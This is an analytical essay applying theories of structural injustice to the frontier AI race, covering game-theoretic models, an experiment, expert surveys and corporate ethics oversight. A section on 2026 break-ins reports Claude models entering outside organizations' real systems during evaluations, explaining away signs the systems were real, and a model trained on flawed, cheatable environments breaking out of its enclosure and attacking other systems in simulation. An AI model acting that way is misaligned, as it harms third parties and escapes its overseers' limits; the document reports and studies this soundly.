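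Ilha notes that the word "fail" in the definitions could cover agents who tried and didn't succeed, but reads McKeown as meaning agents who never tried, at least in deliberate cases. Avoidable cases are less clear. If a city government passes a sensible housing law and a court strikes it down, the government has failed to remedy the problem, but it would be harsh to blame it as much as a government that never drafted a law. Assigning blame for an avoidable injustice therefore also requires knowing what each capable agent attempted.

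### Four questions about housing

The definitions amount to four questions about any social structure. Is the outcome unjust? Is it foreseeable? Can anyone remedy it? Does anyone keep it going for gain? McKeown's discussion of housing answers each at least in part.

She says least about injustice itself. The political philosopher Bufacchi praises her work on structure in *Where is the Injustice in Structural Injustice?* (2024), but complains that she leaves "injustice" undefined. Her book says that domination stops people deciding how to live, and oppression stops them developing their capacities and fulfilling their potential. Bufacchi says he has never met anyone who fulfilled their potential, so he thinks injustice would be everywhere by this test. He also asks who decides whether a group is oppressed, and why only groups should count. These complaints are fair, but the housing case would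 count as an injustice even under a much stricter test. Tenants who can't afford to move depend on people who can evict them, and losing a home is a serious harm on almost any view.

It is also foreseeable that high rents will price poor people out. Researchers have documented this thoroughly, so landlords and officials can hardly claim to be surprised.

McKeown cites *Evicted* (2016), the sociologist Matthew Desmond's study of eviction in Milwaukee, as evidence that someone could remedy the problem. In American housing courts, 90 per cent of landlords have a lawyer, compared with 10 per cent of tenants. A South Bronx programme that gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. This figure alone doesn't show how many of the families would have kept their homes without a lawyer. Legal aid also doesn't add flats to the market, and it wouldn't have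 paid Sandy's deposit. Desmond's larger proposal, housing vouchers for every low-income family, would probably have helped her more. The government could also change its policies of subsidizing expensive developments and sending officers to carry out evictions. The evidence supports McKeown's claim that the government could greatly reduce housing deprivation, even if it could not end it.

Whether anyone keeps an injustice going for gain depends on how we define it. McKeown says that landlords don't benefit from homelessness, but do benefit from high rents and want to maintain their dominant position. McKeown classes housing deprivation as avoidable, which seems right if the injustice is that some people have no home. But if the injustice is the power that landlords have over tenants, it starts to look deliberate, because some landlords preserve that power because they benefit from it.

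The answer can also vary between agents. A legislature might neglect tenants out of indifference while a landlords' lobby works to keep them weak. Calling the whole situation avoidable would understate the lobby's responsibility, while calling it deliberate would accuse the legislature of a plan it never had. It is probably better to ask the fourth question about each powerful agent separately.

### An injustice that fits none of the types

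Three of the questions sort injustices into types: whether the outcome is foreseeable, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether powerful agents intend it. The yes-or-no answers give eight combinations, but two make no sense because nobody can intend an unforeseeable outcome. McKeown's types cover three of the remaining six.

She leaves out the combination in which an injustice is unforeseeable but someone could remedy it. This combination is unlikely to last, because once people notice the injustice they can foresee that it will continue, and it becomes avoidable. She also leaves out the combination in which a powerful agent promotes an injustice for gain but nobody can end it. For example, a company might lobby to prolong an injustice that would have continued anyway.

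The most important omission from McKeown's three types is an injustice that people foresee but nobody intends or can remedy. It can't be pure because it is foreseeable, and it can't be avoidable because no agent can remedy it. Climate change, McKeown's own candidate for a pure injustice, isn't pure either, because scientists have warned about it for decades. It is avoidable or deliberate if states and companies can remedy it, and it fits none of the three types if nobody can.

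Frontier AI developers describe their race in much the same way, as a danger they foresee but can't remove alone. If they are right and the danger amounts to an unintended injustice, it may not fit any category in the typology.

Looser versions of the definition would close the gap. Earlier in her chapter, McKeown describes pure structural injustice as a situation in which constraints make it very difficult for anyone not to take part and the consequences are unintended, without mentioning foreseeability. *Structural Injustice in Contemporary Political Theory* (Bulgan and Gentile, 2024), the introduction to a symposium on her book, also leaves it out. It calls an injustice pure when it arises entirely from social processes and "no single powerful agent" can remedy it. But this makes the category very large, since it would include an injustice that two companies could end by signing a contract,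 so long as neither could end it alone.

One could instead treat the types as points on a scale, with a foreseeable injustice that nobody can yet remedy falling between pure and avoidable. Nuti (2024), in *Towards a Pluralistic Account of Structural Injustice*, does something similar with her own three categories, where a group that fits none of them exactly can still have a place on the spectrum. On this view, people don't deserve blame for failing to do the impossible, but those who foresee an injustice can at least warn others and avoid making it worse. They can also help create an institution that could remedy it. If they refuse to do even that, their own inability to remedy it doesn't excuse them indefinitely.

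### Whose capacity counts?

McKeown's definitions refer to "agents with the capacity to remedy" an injustice, which could mean agents who can each remedy it alone or agents who can only do so together. In *Responsibility* (2022), McKeown writes that agents acting alone can't ameliorate structural injustice, but also that states and multinationals often can change it. These statements are compatible if the first is about individuals, but she doesn't say how to classify an injustice that several powerful agents could remedy only together.

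Neither extreme works well. Suppose we count only what one agent can do alone, and five brands buy everything a factory makes. A brand that paid more would have higher costs than the other four, so none can raise wages for long by itself, though all five could with a shared contract. Under this test, the low wages would count as unavoidable, and companies could escape blame just because there are several of them.

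McKeown evidently doesn't call an injustice avoidable just because everyone acting together could end it. She thinks that everyone acting together could replace the economic system behind climate change, but she still regards climate change as a candidate for pure structural injustice. If what everyone could do together counted, almost every injustice would be avoidable, because people made the structures and could in principle change them.

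A reasonable reading lies in between. Several agents have a joint capacity if they are identifiable, few enough to reach an agreement, and able in practice to hold each other to it. The five brands would probably meet these conditions, but fifty million shoppers would not. Courts and governments can also give a group this capacity, for example by enforcing a contract or permitting an agreement that competition law would otherwise forbid.

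But a group's capacity doesn't belong to each of its members. Bufacchi borrows an example from the political scientist Keith Dowding: conservatives hold six of the nine seats on the US Supreme Court. Together they can win every ideological case, but each has only one vote, just like each liberal. It would be a mistake to blame one judge for failing to do what takes five, though one could still blame him for how he voted or for refusing to discuss the case. Similarly, a brand that offered the others a wage agreement has a much better defence than the brands that refused it.

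"Remedy" is as vague as "capacity", since it could mean ending an injustice or only reducing it. When McKeown discusses sweatshops and evictions, she seems satisfied with measures that would improve matters, but for climate change she considers what it would take to solve the problem. By the lower standard, climate change is avoidable too, since states could cut emissions further. This shift in standard may partly explain why she classifies the examples differently.

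Marin would extend capacity to people at the bottom of a structure as well as the top. Bulgan and Gentile report her worry that McKeown relies too heavily on the powerful to bring about change, which may require many weaker agents to act together. Unions and civil rights movements have changed structures that powerful people defended, which gives Marin some support. But if tenants jointly have the capacity to remedy their own situation, McKeown's definition could make them blameworthy for not using it. To avoid this, capacity would have to depend on what agents risk by acting as well as their chance of success. A tenant who risks her home by joining a rent strike would then have less capacity than a company that risks a quarter's profit.

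### Intention, luck and power

Intention separates deliberate injustice from avoidable injustice, and Bufacchi objects that McKeown never analyses intention. He cites the philosopher Michael Bratman, who distinguishes what people intend from what they do intentionally. On this view, someone who foresees an unwanted side effect and goes ahead anyway brings it about intentionally but does not intend it.

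Suppose a clothing company demands a lower price, knowing that the factory will respond with longer shifts but not caring whether it does. By Bratman's distinction, the company lengthens the shifts intentionally but doesn't intend to lengthen them. McKeown defines deliberate structural injustice as injustice in which powerful agents *intend* the unjust outcome, so this case would seem to be merely avoidable. Yet she also says that clothing companies want workers to remain vulnerable so that the companies can keep exploiting them, which would make the vulnerability part of the plan.

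One way to tell avoidable from deliberate injustice is to ask whether the company would fight a minimum wage that also applied to all its competitors. If it would, it probably depends on the workers' weakness; otherwise, the harm was more likely a side effect. McKeown can blame the company in either case, since it foresaw the harm and could have prevented it. The difference matters more for the remedy, because an indifferent company may welcome a common rule, while one that profits from the injustice will try to block it.

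Bufacchi also worries that McKeown brings back the individual wrongdoer whom the idea of structural injustice was meant to replace. Bulgan and Gentile report similar doubts from two other contributors to the symposium, Marin and Rossella De Bernardi. De Bernardi asks whether an injustice is still structural if particular agents intend it and could change it.

McKeown's chapter considers a related objection, that "deliberate" is the wrong word because nobody controls what a structure produces. She accepts that powerful agents don't always get what they want, since other people's actions may cancel or change the effects of their own. But she thinks that trying to perpetuate an injustice can be blameworthy even when the attempt fails. This is a convincing point about blame, though it doesn't quite show that the injustice is structural. A better reason to call it structural is that clothing companies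 get their power from the suppliers, laws and customers around them. If one company closed, another could take its place, use the same suppliers, serve the same customers and operate under the same laws.

Bufacchi's other main criticism is that McKeown moves too quickly from power to domination. Power in its basic sense is the ability to bring things about, and it can be good or bad. A government that could house everyone has this kind of power whether or not it dominates anybody. McKeown could accept this fairly easily, because the capacity to remedy an injustice is power in this sense. Bufacchi is less fair when he says that she divides people into the powerful and the powerless, since she says explicitly in her chapter that the distinction depends on the context and the relationship.

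He is more convincing when he separates power from luck, a distinction he takes from the political theorist Brian Barry. He suggests that a dominant agent who never has to make a threat may be merely lucky. This doesn't seem true of landlords, who can choose whether to evict someone and can call on the courts if they do. But it may be true of others who benefit, such as homeowners who gain from a housing shortage that lasts because tenants never manage to organize. Those homeowners would profit from the tenants' collective action problem without having caused it.

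Dowding defines social power as the ability to deliberately change other people's incentives to help bring about an outcome. By this definition, the homeowners are not exercising power over the tenants if they only watch their houses rise in value. They would be if they persuaded the city to fine tenants who joined a rent strike, because the fines would give each tenant a reason to stay out of it. Showing that somebody profits from an injustice is therefore not enough to show that it is deliberate. One also needs evidence of what they did to keep it going, such as the lobbying that McKeown attributes to the clothing companies.

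## Does competition make AI development more dangerous?

Even without rivals, a company could take large risks in developing AI because it overestimated how safe its models were, wanted its profits soon, or didn't care about harm to other people. If those were the main causes of danger, developers couldn't blame the race, and slowing it would do little good. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses an economic model to separate some of these causes from competition, splitting the pressure to go fast into impatience, the part of the hazard that falls on others, and the contest for the prize. The charge that the race is unjust depends mainly on the contest.

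### Two developers, two games

Suppose two developers each decide whether to be careful or to cut corners on safety. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cut corners, each gets 2, because neither gains an advantage over the other and both have worse products. If only one cuts corners, it reaches the market first and gets 4, while the careful one gets 1.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem. A developer scores one point more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival cuts corners too. Both developers therefore cut corners and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. Promising to be careful doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

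Now suppose that a developer who cuts corners when the other does not gets a payoff of only 2.5, because the danger also threatens the developer who creates it. The table shows one developer's payoffs in both versions.

| Developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful (both versions) | 3 | 1 |
| Cut corners (first version) | 4 | 2 |
| Cut corners (second version) | 2.5 | 2 |

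In the second version, a developer does better by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or cuts corners. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Both developers being careful is now a stable outcome, as is both cutting corners, and which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. With these numbers, a developer does better on average by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too.

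Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation more likely: trust, a larger gain from mutual care, a larger loss from mutual carelessness, a smaller loss for a developer that is careful alone, and a smaller gain for one that exploits a careful rival. The second version of the game changes only the last. If a reputation for safety also won the careful developer some customers, raising its worst payoff from 1 to 1.5, that developer would need to be only 50 per cent confident that its rival would be careful too. Askell and colleagues add that developers interact repeatedly, so the threat of retaliation can make even a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt.

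Developers' obligations depend on whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs, usually by punishing carelessness. A developer that can't punish its rivals can do little more than ask for a rule and obey it. In a stag hunt, developers can solve much of the problem themselves, because they only need to convince each other that they are being careful, for example by publishing test results or letting inspectors in. A developer may be right in either game that it can't slow down alone, but in a stag hunt that doesn't justify refusing an inspection.

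The game that developers are playing depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, works out where one game turns into the other for two sides deciding whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If the value of winning is W, the loss from a disaster is D, and the chance that the winner's system causes one is q, then building while the other side holds back is worth (1 − q)W − qD, compared with zero for both sides if nobody builds. That value is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D), so above this threshold neither side wants to build unless the other does. If the other side does build, the danger exists anyway, and joining in at least gives a chance of winning.

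The threshold is 50 per cent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. The post points out that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, so by their own estimates they are probably in a stag hunt. One commenter objects that superintelligence might let a leader live indefinitely, in which case winning could be as good for that person as a disaster would be bad. The threshold therefore depends on whose gains and losses count, and the head of a company may find a gamble sensible even if it looks terrible to everyone else.

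### The older models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of the race. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows teams down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the team's level of safety, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster. The teams also feel enmity towards each other, from 0 (they don't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

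If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team's safety level is µ divided by the number of teams and by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With µ at 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 per cent. Halving the enmity between two teams raises their safety level to 1, which removes the risk.

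In this model, the danger rises when teams can see each other's capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, the chance of disaster goes from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead. More teams usually mean more danger, but they make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

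In later models, developers copy whichever strategy is doing well instead of calculating the best one. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) summarizes several of them. The result depends on how much speed developers gain by ignoring safety and how likely this is to cause a disaster. Caution spreads by itself under some conditions, while under others carelessness spreads but society is better off with the faster innovation. Competition leads to the wrong outcome only in a middle region, where carelessness spreads even though caution would be better for everyone. Punishing all unsafe development helps in that region but holds back useful innovation elsewhere. In the models, punishing only developers that break a voluntary safety pledge largely avoids this drawback.

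### Why firms might race at a loss

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, treat the race as a problem of market structure. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They assume that being first to build AGI is enormously valuable, and that AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

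In equilibrium, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety in the way that is best for it, given what the others have chosen. When more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. One explanation is that a firm benefits from its safety work mainly if it wins, and it is less likely to win as the field grows. Even if the industry's total resources stay the same, splitting them among more firms means that AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause doom when it does.

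In the model, firms can also expect to gain from achieving AGI only while the market is below a critical size. Beyond that size, they give up so much safety that AGI has a negative expected value for them, but they race anyway. In an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

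Suppose, for example, that success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the others, that every firm loses 10 if doom occurs, and that the chance of doom is 60 per cent whoever wins. Winning then has an expected value of −2. Staying out while others race has an expected value of −6, and joining with a one-in-five chance of winning has an expected value of −5.2. All the firms would prefer that nobody raced, but none of them gains by leaving on its own.

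This reasoning only works if the firm's own participation adds little danger. If joining raised the chance of doom from 60 to 70 per cent, the firm could expect to lose 6.4 and would do better to stay out. A minor entrant might reasonably think its participation makes little difference, but that is harder to believe of a leading developer whose releases set the pace for everyone else.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help in some circumstances. One is consolidation, since having fewer firms reduces the pressure to hurry. Extra resources, such as computing power, always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer when there are few firms, because each has enough to spend on both speed and safety, but more dangerous when there are many. Limiting computing power could therefore help when many firms are competing but do harm when only a few are. Dziuda suggests limiting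 the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project could also make AGI safer and encourage private firms to take more care.

A firm can also help by committing to slower, safer development. If the commitment is convincing, its rivals should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. In the simple prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, rivals exploit a careful developer. If the model is right that rivals would slow down, a leading developer can do more alone than it usually admits, provided its commitment is credible.

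The model's policies also have drawbacks. Merging laboratories would concentrate power over the technology, which is one of the dangers Altman and Brockman cite in defence of competition. The firms in the model also make their decisions only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course.

### Would more danger slow the race?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. If that risk is low, the firms always race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms roughly keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, much as in a stag hunt.

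Two evenly matched firms earn more by pacing only if the yearly risk of disaster from racing exceeds the extra yearly profit growth that racing brings. If racing adds ten percentage points to that growth, they would tolerate roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster every year. This threshold reflects only the firms' potential loss of profits. The public would presumably want to slow down at a much lower risk, because a disaster might also kill people. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms give some weight to losses to society.

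Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so information just helps the leader judge how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other over time, information also lets each firm check that the other has slowed down.

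*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about whether danger slows a race. It describes a "suicide region" in which firms develop and deploy AGI as fast as they can although they expect to end up worse off, even if the catastrophe could be existential. Much of the difference is probably because the winner in this model gets nearly everything, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms both keep earning until a disaster happens. So whether greater danger slows a race depends partly on how much the winner stands to gain.

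### An experiment with 338 players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a race, whereas models show what would follow if developers behaved in a certain way. The experiment had 338 participants, recruited online, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A round paid each player 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the safe player got 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, and nine on average. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, which the players split if they were level.

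Players who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The more often they had chosen unsafe development, the greater this risk, up to a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair. Over nine rounds, two players who were always safe would get 59 each. Two who were always unsafe could expect about 61 under the lowest cap but only about 7 under the highest. Even under the highest cap, though, a player who chose unsafe development in one round against a consistently safe rival would win the whole prize, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback.

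The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the cap was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the strongest was that players copied their rivals. Among players who had been safe in the previous round and were level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just done so.

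The finding in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely statistically significant, and it wasn't significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. Players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again when they were ahead.

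The experiment is therefore better evidence that unsafe choices spread than that falling behind causes them. Even the copying is only a correlation, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the game. The researchers also acknowledge that every participant had a rival, so the results can't show whether people would have been safer without one. And the players' carelessness endangered only their own earnings, whereas the main worry about AI is the danger to outsiders. People may be more careful when strangers could get hurt, or less careful when someone else bears the loss, and this experiment can't show which.

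### Evidence from companies and experts

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, which had all published principles and set up review processes. Frimpong concludes that the people in charge of these processes could often give advice but had limited power to change or delay a release when competition was intense. Frimpong uses the term "ethics suppression" for formal ethical oversight that has little effect on decisions.

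The clearest examples come from Google, which dismissed the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, and from OpenAI, where prominent safety researchers left. At Meta, Frimpong finds that oversight often responded to problems after release instead of preventing them. Microsoft, which had a formal review system before the current rush, had less visible conflict, but Frimpong still treats it as exposed to the same pressure.

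The study has serious limits, some of which Frimpong acknowledges. One researcher did all the coding, using only public documents and no interviews. Frimpong also chose companies that had both strong competitors and documented controversies, so the study can't show that one caused the other. Google's dismissals took place in 2020 and 2021, before the release of ChatGPT set off the most intense phase of the race. And if Microsoft fits the pattern despite having little visible conflict, it is unclear what evidence would count against the pattern. Still, the study makes it plausible that companies can keep their safety teams while taking away their influence, which would be hard for outsiders to detect.

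*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons, over three rounds. The experts gave competitive dynamics an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. They estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual, and a chance of 10 per cent or less if practical safety measures were in place. They assigned most of the responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers, governments and other rule-setting bodies.

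These figures describe what experts believe, not how often such catastrophes happen. The definition of a catastrophe is also broad, since it includes financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths. More importantly, the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of releasing unsafe systems. The experts therefore judged how bad the consequences of such a race would be, on the assumption that racing makes AI less safe.

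A more direct test would compare developers facing strong competition with similar developers facing little, and none of these studies does that. Companies' internal records would help, as would cases where a developer changed its safety policy and cited its rivals as the reason. It is reasonable to believe that competition adds to the danger, but nobody can say by how much until there is more evidence of this kind.

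### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also make products safer. Askell and colleagues point out that customers will pay less for a product they know is dangerous, and that accidents damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. If everyone knew exactly how safe each product was and markets worked perfectly, companies would spend the right amount on safety. A company with no rivals might have less reason to worry about losing customers after an accident.

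AI is far from meeting these conditions. Most customers can't judge the safety of a complex model any more than passengers can judge the software in an aircraft. Companies can also overestimate the safety of their own models, which would lead them to spend too little on safety even without competition. Some of the harm also falls on people who aren't customers. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers.

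Competition may therefore have opposite effects on different kinds of safety. A business will probably stop paying for a model that deletes its files, so developers have a strong reason to fix that. The same business might never find out that the model could help a stranger plan an attack, and fixing this would bring the developer little extra revenue. Evidence that models are becoming more reliable for users doesn't show that competition is making them safer for everyone else.

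Liability is meant to make companies pay for the harm they cause to outsiders. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. But ordinary lawsuits can't recover more than a company has, so they probably work better against frequent, moderate harms than against the rare disasters that most worry developers.

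### Is it really a race?

Some critics accept that developers are hurrying but deny that they are in a race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race even when speed isn't in their interest. She compares this to chess champions playing fiercely at an event that isn't a chess tournament, because all the prizes are for checkers. She suggests that AI developers may be like cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers.

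This doesn't refute the claim that racing is dangerous. If developers cut testing because they believe they are in a race, their models will be less safe whether or not they are right. But it does weaken the excuse that the race leaves them no choice. Developers who say this are assuming that speed serves their interests and that their rivals would never agree to slow down. If speed is bad even for the company that wins, their rivals also have a reason to slow down, and someone could try to persuade them.

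Arbel and Tokson (2026) make a related case about the United States and China in a Lawfare article, *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. They argue that AI has no finish line and that a lead doesn't last, because knowledge spreads quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. By proving that the approach worked, OpenAI showed its competitors where to put their effort. Anthropic has also accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers.

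Arbel and Tokson think the commercial rewards are also modest, since customers can easily switch to a cheaper or better model. They acknowledge that an AI able to improve itself might give its owner a lasting lead, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let competitors catch up. This is the least certain part of their argument, and many who want to race are counting on a lasting lead.

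For companies, though, short leads can make speed more valuable, because they leave little time to recover training costs. Arbel and Tokson's evidence weakens the idea that one country or company will win permanently, but it does much less to weaken Askell and colleagues' account of a permanent contest for small leads.

Arbel and Tokson accept that racing is dangerous, and they worry most that it rewards speed over caution. They also think that talk of a race can help create one. If each country treats the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, both will soon have plenty of evidence that they are racing. They add that the race may put real pressure on a company or merely give it an excuse for neglecting safety. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the company would lose by taking more time, as well as how fast its rivals are moving.

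## Who is harmed or endangered by the race, and is that unjust?

A dangerous race isn't necessarily unjust. For Young and McKeown, it is a structural injustice only if it leads to the oppression or domination of some social group, so anyone who makes that charge has to identify the group. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, divide the idea into a structural explanation of how an outcome arises and a theory of justice that explains why it is wrong. They add that structural injustices usually involve categories such as race, gender, age and ability. No group defined by such a category is obviously the victim of the frontier AI race.

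Their main example also shows why the explanation matters. American hospitals used an algorithm to pick patients for extra care, and it picked too few Black patients because its designers had used past medical spending as a measure of need. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. This is an injustice involving AI, but a supplier with no competitors could have made the same mistake. A harm counts against the race only if it would probably shrink once developers stopped racing.

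### People exposed to a danger they did not accept

The largest group that the race may endanger is everyone who would suffer in a catastrophe and has no say over how companies build AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a contest between the United States and China to build AGI: the other side might win, the contest might cause a war, and people might lose control of the technology.

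The danger of war depends most directly on competition. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. States losing ground might let machines make nuclear launch decisions, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war, or one might strike early for fear of falling behind. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack.

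A developer without rivals would create little of this danger, but it could still lose control of its own AI. The race increases the risk of losing control only to the extent that it weakens safety work. It plausibly does, but nobody has measured by how much.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) is about whether it is unjust to put people in danger without asking them. It starts from a protest in Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his mother complained that nobody had asked the family whether they wanted to take part in the test. The boy was unhurt, but most people would probably think the family had a legitimate complaint.

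Maheshwari and Nyholm think the complaint is about domination. They follow the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with their choices at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes. People who impose a risk dominate those exposed to it in this way when they have more power, those exposed can't easily escape, and nobody holds the powerful side in check. Chandler fits this fairly well. The companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were looser and they could develop their products faster than competitors. No law required anyone to consult the residents.

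People depend on frontier developers even more than Chandler's residents depended on Google, because a family that can move out of a town has nowhere to go in a global catastrophe. Developers also release new models every few months, so they exercise their power repeatedly. It is more debatable whether anyone checks that power. Developers answer to courts, customers and some regulators, and American voters can press Congress for a law. A farmer in Kenya faces much the same danger from an AI that escapes control, but has no vote in the United States and no influence over China. If the race dominates anyone, it most clearly dominates people like the farmer, who live outside the countries that are racing.

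### Tracing the 2026 break-ins

The break-ins of summer 2026 also put outsiders at risk without their consent. These break-ins are a useful test of whether anyone can trace a particular harm to competition, because the companies published detailed accounts of them.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, its rival Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered an outside organization's real systems. The two organizations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, and one of the three hadn't been the model's target.

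The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor, which left the test machines with an internet connection that neither knew about. A laboratory without competitors could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims and conduct don't match what its makers intend. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' conduct. The company now thought that the models might have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and that they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

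Competition may have contributed to the incidents through its effect on training. Models learn partly by attempting tasks in artificial environments, and some of these have flaws that let a model succeed by cheating. Anthropic suspects that such flaws partly explain the incidents. To test this, the company trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, the model then broke out of its enclosure and attacked other companies' systems to a greater degree than before. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, and it found problems in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use.

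To blame the race, one has to show that competition caused haste, that haste let flawed environments through, and that the flaws made the models reckless. Anthropic's account supports the last two steps fairly well, although the experiment deliberately exaggerated the flaws and the company denies that cheating was the only cause. There is much less evidence for the first step. Anthropic says it was making environments faster than ever, but not that it did so because of its rivals. Even without rivals, it might have hurried just as much to get a better model sooner.

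The incidents are good evidence that hasty development endangers outsiders, but only weak evidence that competition caused the haste. Internal messages in which managers weighed a safety check against a competitor's release date would be stronger evidence of that. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, may be able to look for such messages, because Anthropic has given it access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

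### People who already bear the costs

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that talk of superintelligence draws attention and money away from the harm AI does now. They work at AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of AI. They point out that estimates of catastrophe are experts' personal judgments, not observed frequencies as with coin flips. If one multiplies even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by countless future lives, the result outweighs any wrong to people alive today.

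This is a fair criticism of false precision. But people can object to the AI race without knowing the exact odds of harm, just as the family in Chandler could object to the cars without knowing the exact odds of an accident. Since the break-ins, it has also been harder to dismiss loss of control over a model as speculation.

The people who write and label data for AI are among those already harmed. Many have low and unstable pay, work alone and suffer physical or psychological distress. In her master's thesis, *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, Sharma (2025) applies McKeown's types of structural injustice to AI companies' supply chains. She classes the harm from mining as avoidable, because years of reporting have made it foreseeable. She classes the exploitation of data workers as deliberate, because powerful companies maintain the arrangements that make this labour profitable.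 She finds that power is concentrated in the multinationals at the end of the chain.

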